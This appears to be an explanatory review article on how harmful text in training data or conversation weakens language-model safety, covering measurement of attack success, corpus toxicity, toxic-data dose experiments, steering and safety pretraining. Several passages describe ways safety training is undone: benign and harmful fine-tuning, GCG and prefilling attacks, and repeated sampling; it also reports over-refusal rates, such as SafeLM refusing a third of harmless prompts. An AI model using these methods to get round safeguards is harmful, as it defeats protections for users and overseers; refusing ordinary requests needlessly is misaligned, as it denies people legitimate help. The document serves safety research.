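# How harmful text seen in pre-training or in conversation can weaken the safety of language models

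## What exposure means and how loss of safety is measured

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a token). Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models and train the assistants to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or help with harassing somebody. This training does not always work. One suspected cause is harmful text, such as hate speech, propaganda or guides to committing crimes. Such text appears in the web pages that developers train a model on, and in the conversations and documents that the model processes once people use it. Experiments on whether either kind of exposure makes a model less safe afterwards have had mixed results.

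### How developers make a model

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage. Developers collect a body of text (a corpus), mostly from the web, and have the model predict each token from the tokens before it. A number called the loss measures how far off each prediction was. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss slightly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists two common corpora, RedPajama at 1 trillion tokens and Nemotron-CC at 7 trillion.

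Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since either can follow a question on a web page.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample dialogues and on ratings of its answers, and the part that teaches it to refuse harmful requests is called safety training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that pre-training supplies the vast majority of a model's training data, while developers usually add the assistant and its values only at the end. They worry that this leaves the values as "a thin overlay" on habits the model has already formed in pre-training.

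Companies can also fine-tune a finished assistant, meaning they train it further, to make it better at, say, chemistry or answering their customers' questions.

### Exposure in training and exposure in context

Harmful text in any of these stages counts as exposure in training. It changes the model's weights, so its effects are present in every conversation until later training undoes them.

During a conversation, by contrast, the model's weights stay fixed. Each message by the user or the assistant is a turn. Before each reply, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far as one long text, with markers that show who wrote each message, and the model predicts what comes next. An insult from twenty turns ago is therefore still part of the text, and so is a web page that a search tool fetched. Harmful material in this text is exposure in context. It disappears when a new conversation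 starts, unless the product saves notes from old conversations and inserts them into new ones.

Researchers can vary the dose, meaning the amount or share of harmful text, in both training and conversation. The dose might be 5% of a training corpus, or ten hostile messages out of twenty in a conversation. The remedies differ more, because a developer can filter a corpus before training by removing documents with a rule or a classifier, but cannot filter in advance what a user will type.

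### Measuring safety before and after

Researchers usually measure loss of safety by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. A lower rate means a safer model. Suppose a model complies with 6 of 200 harmful requests, a rate of 3%. A researcher then trains it on a batch of hateful forum posts and repeats the same requests. The model now complies with 70 of them, or 35%, so the rate has risen by 32 percentage points.

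A judge decides whether each reply complies with the request. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for phrases like "I'm sorry", or, very often, another language model. Some studies report a safe-response rate instead of an attack success rate. This is the share of replies that the judge labels safe, so higher is safer. It equals 100% minus the attack success rate if the requests, replies and judge's criterion are all the same, but often they aren't. A garbled reply to a harmful request may count as safe without being a refusal, and mixing harmless questions into a test raises the safe-response rate even if the model is no safer.

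Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes can manufacture a difference between two models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through the arithmetic. Let α be the true rate at which a model complies. Let TPR be the share of real compliances that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as compliance. The attack success rate that a researcher should expect to measure is

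TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both comply half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each, but their expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. The scores differ because the judge flags 76% of real compliances and wrongly flags 16% of the other replies from one system, against 90% and 30% for the other. The same problem could affect studies of exposure, because a model may write longer or stranger replies after extra training, and a judge tuned on the old style may misread them. Checking the judge against human labels separately for each model would reveal such differences, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies of attacks on models rarely do this.

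The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on one try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues put plain harmful requests, with no clever attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older assistant from Meta. They tried each request 50 times at a setting that makes replies highly random, and counted it as successful if any of the 50 replies was. This gave a success rate of 83%. An attack success rate of 20% can therefore mean different things in two papers if they allow different numbers of attempts. Minder and colleagues, for example, count most attacks as successful if any one of five replies complies.

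Some test requests are not harmful. One set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined contains a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it is hardly a safety failure.

The opposite failure is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so a low rate means little without knowing how the model responds to ordinary questions. Minder and colleagues measured both attack success and over-refusal. Their own small models refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of harmless prompts. SafeLM, which another group trained on cleaned-up web data, had a lower attack success rate but refused 33.2% of the harmless prompts.

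### Why a comparison needs a control

In the made-up example, the rate rose from 3% to 35% after training on hateful posts. The further training itself, rather than the hateful content, might be responsible for the rise. To find out, the researcher needs a control, which is the same starting model given the same amount of further training without the harmful text. If training on an equal quantity of gardening posts takes the rate to 25%, then only 10 of the 32 points are due to the hateful content. Even that 10-point difference is uncertain, because with 200 requests per model its margin of error is about 9 points either way (treating the two sets of replies as independent).

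The gardening result is more plausible than it sounds, because further training on harmless data, called benign fine-tuning, can accidentally undo much of a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 that complied with none of the requests in a standard harmful set. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, it complied with 66.96%. Using 5,000 examples instead raised compliance only to 67.88%, so 100 examples were enough to cause nearly all of the damage.

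Minder and colleagues found a similar effect with 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. The attack success rate on one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When they mixed 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry material, the rate returned to about 2%.

Harmful data seems to weaken safety more than harmless data does. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, caused a substantial loss of safety in two models, though a less severe one than training on harmful examples did. A study of harmful exposure has to estimate the difference between these two losses, which it cannot do by only comparing a model before and after training on harmful data.

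For pre-training, a control takes a lot of compute because it means training a second model from scratch. Minder and colleagues gave their "filtered" model the same batches of text as the ordinary one, but switched off the loss on every document that a classifier had scored as harmful, so the model never learned to predict those documents. The comparison is still not perfectly equal, because the filtered model learned from roughly 27.6 billion fewer tokens out of 500 billion. For a conversation, the control is a harmless conversation with as many turns and about as much text, because length alone might make a model less likely to refuse.

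### How much harmful text web corpora contain

Most web corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned versions of it. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites an often-repeated 2021 estimate that 2–6% of Common Crawl pages contain hate speech and about 2% contain sexually explicit material. That estimate is based on 1% of the archive's files and relies largely on keywords to identify these pages. Keywords can misclassify pages because a page on suicide prevention shares much of its vocabulary with a page that encourages suicide.

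Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tried to sort pages by intent and severity. They use five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (mainly misinformation and bias), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm such as suicide and eating disorders. Within each category, a page is Safe if it has nothing to do with the harm, Topical if it discusses the harm neutrally (such as a history of riots), and Toxic if it promotes the harm or gives instructions for it (such as a guide to buying drugs on the dark web).

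To apply the scheme at scale, the researchers wrote a long prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it label 3 million pages, one million from each of three corpora. The shares were as follows.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
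| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic, total | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, total | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4 was filtered with lists of banned domains and words, which, judging by the table, mostly removed pornography. Sexual content accounts for 1.7 of the 2 points by which C4 is cleaner than Common Crawl. Hate and ideological harm are slightly more common in C4 than in Common Crawl, perhaps because the filtering also removed shopping pages and left a larger share of news and discussion. The figure for hate is also far below the 2021 estimate, probably largely because the definition no longer includes pages that quote a slur to report on it.

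These percentages are less reliable than they look. Mendu and colleagues checked the prompt against 491 pages that two experts had labelled. The experts agreed with 87% of its Toxic labels (its precision), and it found 79% of the pages they had labelled Toxic (its recall). But Mendu and colleagues had deliberately chosen pages with a high share of harmful content. In a random sample, where perhaps 96 pages in 100 are not Toxic, a false-alarm rate of 1% would add about one percentage point to the measured share of Toxic pages. Minder and colleagues had this problem with a different classifier, which flagged 4.7% of the documents in Dolma 3, another web-based corpus, as harmful. When they had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck 975 documents from the most severe class, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign. Typical mistakes included safety data sheets, source code and spam.

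Running GPT-4o over trillions of tokens would cost far too much, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train HarmFormer, a small classifier with 149 million parameters (weights) that handles up to 1,024 tokens of a page at once. On held-out pages, its precision for Toxic content was 0.88 and its recall 0.81, which gives an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, of 0.85. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, not human ones, so HarmFormer may have learned GPT-4o's errors without this lowering its scores. The F1 of 0.85 is also an average over categories that varied widely, with 0.91 for sexual content and 0.51 for hate and violence.

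Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that report on harm, such as a news story quoting a hateful statement without endorsing it. Filtering with HarmFormer would therefore remove some of the text that shows a model how people discuss hatred or violence without promoting them. Models trained on only the safest pages can be less safe.

The share of harmful pages in a corpus can also differ from the share a particular model sees in training, because developers filter some documents and repeat others. *Apertus* (2025), an open model, used a toxicity filter on much of its web data before pre-training, but not on its code, mathematics and education-focused sets. Other developers repeat the documents they consider good, and some documents in the Dolma 3 mix appear up to seven times.

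Mendu and colleagues also tested how models respond to harmful text. Their benchmark, HAVOC, contains 10,376 openings taken from web pages, each cut off where a toxic continuation seemed most likely. Six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continued each opening by 200 tokens, and GPT-4o labelled 26.7% of all the continuations Toxic. The rate was 9.6% after Safe openings and 76% after Toxic ones. It was 12.3% after Topical openings, as the conference version of *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) defines that group; the preprint also counts Safe openings in it.

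The 76% figure overstates the effect of exposure in context, because GPT-4o judged the opening and the continuation together. A Toxic opening could earn the label even when the model added something mild. These were also base models without safety training, so they had no refusals to lose. For exposure in training, the six models leaked at similar rates, which Mendu and colleagues take as a hint that cleaner data would help. The evidence is weak because none of the six was a control trained on clean pages, an experiment they leave to future work.

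## Adding toxic text to pre-training in measured doses

Researchers can test how toxic text affects a model by training several models that differ only in how much of it was in their training data. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed toxic text from a corpus. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added it instead and found that a moderate amount made their models easier to detoxify afterwards.

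### Earlier experiments with removing and labelling

Longpre and colleagues pre-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and another corpus, the Pile. They scored each document with Perspective, a classifier that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. Their strictest filter removed every C4 document that scored above 0.3, or 39% of the corpus.

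The model trained on the remaining text produced 52% less toxic output than the model trained on everything. It was also worse at recognising toxic text, even though Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the recognition task before testing. On the hardest of four recognition tests, it scored 75.6, compared with 84.2 for the model trained on everything. Its question-answering scores were 2.7% lower on average, though perhaps only because it had less text to learn from.

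Longpre and colleagues also tried the reverse and removed the least toxic 8% of C4. Toxicity recognition improved slightly on all four tests and question answering improved by 1.7%, but toxic output rose by about 16%. Since later training can curb toxic output, they suggested that developers use pre-training to make models good at recognising toxicity. They did not test whether toxic output is easier to curb in such models.

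Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the toxic text and labelled it. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, putting a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its score from a toxicity classifier. When they prompted the trained model with the "good" marker, its output had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.0141 after ordinary pre-training. Filtering was the second most effective method. Introducing the markers only for the second half of training worked less well than using them from the start. The same classifier labelled the training sentences and scored the output, so the results would not show any kind of toxicity it misses.

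Labelling also seems to help in fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen-2-7B, a base model, on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies to Reddit posts, using prompts that explicitly asked for a mean or harassing reply. With four of the five wordings tried for this request, the model's later output was less harassing than that of a baseline trained without it.

### The dose experiment

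Li and colleagues added toxic text without labels. They trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from scratch on C4 mixed with posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. The posts come from a collection that *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes as 4 million discussions from /pol/, a board notorious for racist, sexist and obscene remarks.

Li and colleagues did two training runs at each of six doses of toxic text: 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. They kept the amount of C4 fixed so that no model could do worse because it had seen less clean text, so the total grew with the dose, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. By these totals, 4chan made up about 22% of the largest corpus, not 25%. Even the 0% corpus included some toxic text, because C4 contains some toxic pages.

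The design lacks a control model trained with the same amount of extra text from a polite forum. Apart from its toxicity, 4chan differs from C4 in being conversational, full of slang and made up of short posts, and any of these differences could affect the results.

Before any detoxification, the models' output became more toxic with each increase in the dose of toxic text up to 20%, as one would expect. Li and colleagues had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets: ToxiGen, which concerns 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective scored the output, here on a scale from 0 to 100. With a 10% dose, the score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts.

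The models got steadily better at recognising toxic text as the dose increased, which fits what Longpre and colleagues had found. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.8% at the 20% dose and 31.4% at 25%.

### Entanglement

Li and colleagues base their explanation of why toxic data might help on how a model stores concepts. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts correspond to a direction in this space, so the further a point lies in the direction for toxicity, the more toxic the text probably is.

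A model has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Some have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as one of them.

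Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medicine. Pushing the activations 5 units away from toxicity also moves them 4 units along the medicine direction, and the model may start to write nonsense about illnesses. A gentler push does less damage but leaves more toxicity in place. With an overlap of 0.2, the same 5-unit push moves the activations only 1 unit along the medicine direction.

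Rare concepts should be more entangled because training reduces the total loss, and an overlap between concepts adds to that loss only when it causes a wrong prediction. If toxic text is rare, confusing toxicity with something else causes few wrong predictions, so training does little to give toxicity a direction of its own.

Li and colleagues tested this on a toy model with four-dimensional activations. Its training data had 12 features, four sequences from each of three random processes. With N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature must have an entanglement of at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. The researchers made one process rarer than the others and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The rare features were more entangled than the common ones, but the gap closed as their share of the data grew. The common features had an average entanglement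 of about 0.8, so even when the gap closed, none of the features were well separated.

Li and colleagues trained a probe on each of OLMo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, to tell toxic from harmless ToxiGen texts. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. On average, the probes were about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate in the model with the 25% dose than in the one trained only on C4. More of the probes in the 25% model also reached very high accuracy.

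Higher probe accuracy means that toxicity is easier to detect in the activations, but it does not measure how much the toxicity direction overlaps with other directions. Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. For the model trained on 4chan, the list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews". Its toxicity direction may therefore still overlap with directions that represent the groups 4chan users insult. The list for the clean model contains "Gay", which suggests the same problem.

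### Steering and other ways to detoxify

Steering uses these directions to change a model's output without changing its weights. Li and colleagues used a version called inference-time intervention. They selected the 30 attention heads whose activations best separated toxic from harmless text, then shifted those activations away from toxicity at every token the model generated. They tried three strengths of this shift.

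They also tried prompting, using an instruction to be respectful, and two common kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on sample answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. The table compares the clean model with the one with a 10% dose. Lower numbers are better throughout, and the loss on ordinary web text shows how much each method damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

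| Method | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% dose | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% dose | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
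| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model with the 10% dose was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every method. For steering, 10% was the best dose. At higher doses, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. For fine-tuning and DPO, the best dose was 10% on Real Toxicity Prompts and 15% on ToxiGen, and results on both were worse at 20%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount for their own models by experiment.

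The steering results are less impressive when loss is considered. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means its uncertainty about the next token grew from the equivalent of about 14 equally likely options to about 25. The clean model's loss rose much less at the same setting, which is the opposite of what lower entanglement should produce. However, the same setting may push one model harder than the other, so comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer.

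On ToxiGen, the 10% model still has much lower toxicity, scoring 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model only gets down to 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 10% model's advantage almost disappears at the stronger steering settings, where it scores 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scores 13.3 at 2.88. Steering may have worked better on ToxiGen because Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen texts.

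The DPO results are better evidence that the toxic data helped. DPO requires no probes, and developers already use it to make assistants. The two models also had nearly the same loss after DPO, yet the one with the 10% dose was less than half as toxic as the other on Real Toxicity Prompts.

Two later papers support the idea that steering works better on well-separated concepts, though not by varying the pre-training data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets of model behaviours and found that steering had a larger effect where the activations for opposite behaviours overlapped less. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how directly a model's output layer can decode a concept from the activations. This measure correlated strongly with the effect of steering in five models (0.86 to 0.91). But steering had no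 effect on some concepts that were present in the activations but that the output layer could not decode, so an accurate probe does not guarantee that steering will work.

### Harmful requests, other harms and larger models

A model with a low toxicity score may still comply with harmful requests. Perspective scores text for rude and hateful language, so a politely worded guide to building a bomb can score low.

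Li and colleagues ran one test with harmful requests. They took 200 from AdvBench, a standard set, and attacked the models with GCG, a program that uses a model's weights to search for text that makes the model comply. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the one with the 10% dose. Strong steering reduced the rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. With 200 requests, that 7.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. Strong steering also damaged the 10% model's text more than the clean model's, and some attacks may have failed only because the reply was garbled. Neither model had gone through safety training, so the test cannot show whether toxic pre-training data makes learned refusals more robust.

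The experiment also covers only one kind of harm. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suspect that the benefit of harmful data is limited to general tendencies, such as being abusive or trying to help with harmful requests. A model can pick these up from many sources, and filtering may not prevent them. SafeLM's developers likewise found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to attack. Precise technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and O'Brien and colleagues expect removing those documents to make a model safer. If they are right, Li and colleagues' result is no reason to keep weapon-making instructions in a training corpus.

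Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Li and colleagues' experiment at any model size. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) comes closest to testing how toxic data affects models before post-training, though it used very small models and measured social bias. Removing the 3.39% of training sentences that were toxic reduced bias significantly and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the toxic content caused part of the bias. This is consistent with the higher toxicity of Li and colleagues' models before detoxification, but it doesn't show how easy the bias would be to remove later.

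Larger models may need no extra toxic text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when a simple linear formula can capture how a model gets from one part of a fact to the other, such as from France to Paris. The formula consistently worked in OLMo-1B once the two terms had appeared together about 4,000 times on average, and in the larger OLMo-7B after about 1,000 times, regardless of when in training the model saw them. The study covered only facts and three models, so the thresholds may not carry over to toxicity.

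If they do, the total amount of toxic text a model has seen matters, rather than that text's share of the corpus. Li and colleagues' 10% dose was roughly 2 billion tokens. The documents that Minder and colleagues flagged as harmful total about 27.6 billion tokens, more than Li and colleagues' largest corpus. Even if many of those documents were flagged wrongly, a large model trained on ordinary web text could well have seen enough toxic text already. The developer of such a model would need to know how much of that text can be filtered out before later detoxification becomes harder, and Li and colleagues' experiment does not show this.

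## Removing, rewriting and labelling harmful web pages

Developers can leave harmful pages out of a corpus, rewrite them or label them. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried all three on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Leaving the pages out made their model slightly less safe, while rewriting and labelling them made it much safer. The resulting model, SafeLM, refused a third of the harmless prompts in Minder and colleagues' tests.

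### Scoring the pages

Maini and colleagues worked with the training data of SmolLM2, a family of small open models from Hugging Face. The web pages in this data come mainly from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, so the data was already fairly clean. The researchers scored each page for harm from 0 to 5 and used the score to decide what to do with it.

| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
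|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children | Kept unchanged |
| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Minor insults, passing mentions of political or religious beliefs, medical advice without a disclaimer | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of weapons or self-harm | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to crimes | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
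| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for crimes | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

A page gets the score of its highest-scoring part. The scale is strict. In one example from the scoring instructions, a remark that people should overthrow the government because it is corrupt gets a 4.

Maini and colleagues scored the pages by combining Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model, with a much smaller model trained for the task. They checked both against scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They preferred flagging too many pages to missing harmful ones, so the combined classifier also flagged some harmless pages. The models they rejected made stranger mistakes. One gave a page of Christmas worksheets for small children a 3 for "illegal activity", and another gave a page about motorised sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure.

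### From a harmful page to training text

For example, an invented forum post explains how to secretly read a partner's messages. It scores 5 because it gives instructions for something illegal. A language model turns the post into a short dialogue in which a user asks how to get into a partner's phone. The assistant declines, explains that this would violate the partner's privacy, and suggests talking about the lack of trust instead. A language model then rewrites the dialogue as an article on digital privacy, in the style of an educational website. The article keeps the moral point but no longer has a user or an assistant.

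A milder post might claim that all women who lock their phones are cheating. That is a stereotype, so the post would score 3, and Llama 3.1 8B would rewrite it for middle-school students. The software picks the format at random from a list that includes a podcast, a textbook chapter, a script for a teacher and a conversation between a parent and a child. The teacher's script might explain why some people believe the claim and why it is unfair.

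Maini and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep the original's ideas and facts but make every sentence safe even when read out of context. They needed several attempts to get the instructions right. In an early version, they asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, and the results often left out important information.

### The warning tag and SafeBeam

The last measure is a warning tag, a special token that marks text as potentially unsafe. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random in about 5% of positions in text that had scored as unsafe, and never in safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% worked best. This step apparently puts the original forum post back into the corpus with tags scattered through it, which would mean that the safest version of the model was pre-trained on harmful pages.

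A model trained this way predicts the tag when a text is turning harmful, and a decoding method called SafeBeam uses these predictions. Decoding is the procedure that selects tokens from a model's predictions. Ordinary decoding draws one likely token at a time. Beam search, an older alternative, develops several candidate texts in parallel, and SafeBeam adds a check to it:

1. Extend each candidate text with several likely next tokens.
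2. For each extended text, compute the probability that the warning tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the texts for which this probability is highest.
4. Keep the most likely of the remaining texts and start again.

Suppose a reply about the partner's phone has four possible openings, and the probability of the tag after them is 30%, 20%, 2% and 1%. SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most likely. The other two probably lead towards a refusal. SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates, so it would also drop two of four harmless openings of a cake recipe.

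### What each measure added

Maini and colleagues pre-trained one model on each data mixture and gave every model the same post-training, including safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on benign data, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The harmful test requests came from four standard sets: HarmBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. The table also gives average accuracy on nine tests of general ability where Maini and colleagues report it.

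| Pre-training data | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral-education texts | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus the warning tag, using SafeBeam | 8.4% | – |

After safety training but before the mathematics fine-tuning, all the models had attack success rates near zero, so testing only at that stage would have shown no benefit from safety pretraining. The base models, however, differed when given the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The ordinary one complied in 44% of cases and the safety-pretrained one in 11%.

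The refusal dialogues and moral lessons together lowered the rate by 13.6 points, but this may have little to do with exposure to harmful subjects. They gave the model a lot of extra practice in refusing throughout pre-training. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% is also hard to attribute, because both the training data and the decoding method change in the last row.

Maini and colleagues tested whether the tag has to be in the pre-training data. When they introduced it only in post-training, the attack success rate after benign fine-tuning was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tag was there from the start. They conclude that later training can't remove harmful habits learned in pre-training. A simpler explanation is that the model saw far more tagged text when tagging began in pre-training.

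### Did the missing pages make the model less safe?

The table shows a surprising rise, from 38.8% to 43.8%, when the model trained only on the safest pages. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text fails to learn how to respond to it. This fits Li and colleagues' idea that a model represents rare concepts less distinctly. However, even the safe-only model saw plenty of harmful requests, along with refusals, in its post-training data.

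The two training runs also differed in more than exposure to harm. Removing every page with a score above 0 removes pages that mention alcohol or somebody's religion, and harmless pages that the classifiers flagged by mistake. The remaining pages cover a different mix of topics and are fewer in number, so the safe-only model must have trained on less text, repeated some pages more often or drawn more heavily on other sources. General ability barely changed across nine tests, so the lost data probably didn't have a large effect, but none of the tests concerned sensitive subjects. A control model trained with the same number of harmless pages removed, like the control in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, would help show whether these differences mattered.

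The 5-point rise could also be due to chance. Maini and colleagues report one figure for each mixture and no repeated pre-training runs, so it's unclear how much two models trained on identical data would differ. The limited number of test requests adds more uncertainty. If the four sets have their usual sizes, from 50 to 520 requests, and count equally in the average, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way (treating the replies as independent). The rise is within that margin, but the fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is far outside it.

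The safe-only result is therefore weak evidence that removing harmful pages makes a model less safe, but better evidence that removing them did not make this model noticeably safer.

### Filtering and rewriting in an artificial world

It is hard to control what a model sees when it trains on real web pages, since nobody can be sure what a trillion tokens contain. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), who are not the Li and colleagues who trained models on 4chan, avoided this problem by inventing a small medical world of drugs and their effects. For example, drug A might lower blood pressure and drug B might cause heart failure. The training text states such links in both directions, from drug to effect and from effect to drug.

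The only statements that count as harmful are those that start from a dangerous effect and name a drug that causes it, since a poisoner would want to know this. A statement that starts from the drug, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", counts as harmless because a patient may need to know about side effects.

Li, Tang and colleagues pre-trained small models (135 million parameters) on different versions of this text and taught them to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused when asked directly. The researchers then attacked the models with benign fine-tuning and with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first word or words of the model's reply and has the model continue.

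With the harmful statements removed, the prefilling attack still succeeded 30.6% of the time, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 43.2%. The model had learned from the harmless statements which drug causes heart failure, and it could work back from the effect to the drug. Also removing every statement about a dangerous effect cut both rates to nearly zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9% because the model had lost much of its useful medical knowledge.

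Rewriting did worse than removal. When the researchers replaced each harmful statement with one that described the effect as dangerous, the two attacks succeeded 43.0% and 62.0% of the time. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, however, adding rewritten pages had made the model safer. The results probably differ because of the kind of harm involved. A rewritten rant about women teaches a better attitude than the original, but a model can still learn which substance is poisonous from a warning that names it.

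This world shows that a corpus with no harmful statements can still produce a model that gives harmful answers. But it is tiny, and its facts are unusually easy to reverse, so we can't use it to estimate how often a real model would work out something dangerous from harmless pages.

### How SafeLM does in other groups' tests

Li, Tang and colleagues also compared SafeLM with a model trained with their own method, safety reflection. They cut each training page into segments of up to about 100 words and put a short verdict after each one, either safe or unsafe with a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict, they added a token that signals the model to stop. In SafeLM's training data, the tag sits at random positions and can come before the harmful passage. Li, Tang and colleagues argue that SafeLM therefore learns to mark harmful text but not to judge what it has just written, and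 that its tag does little without SafeBeam.

The safety-reflection model was trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, as was an ordinary model for comparison. Both models and SafeLM refused nearly every direct request. SafeLM and the ordinary model did much worse under prefilling attacks and the automated GCG attack. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, these two models complied with more than 75% of requests. With SafeBeam, SafeLM still complied with more than 60%, while the safety-reflection model complied with 7%.

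That 7% depends on help from the company that runs the model. Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that the company would mix about 30 of its own post-training examples into a customer's fine-tuning data, and did so for all three models. For their own model, they also started each reply with the token that opens a verdict. Without these two measures, its rate rose to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning and to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out both measures.

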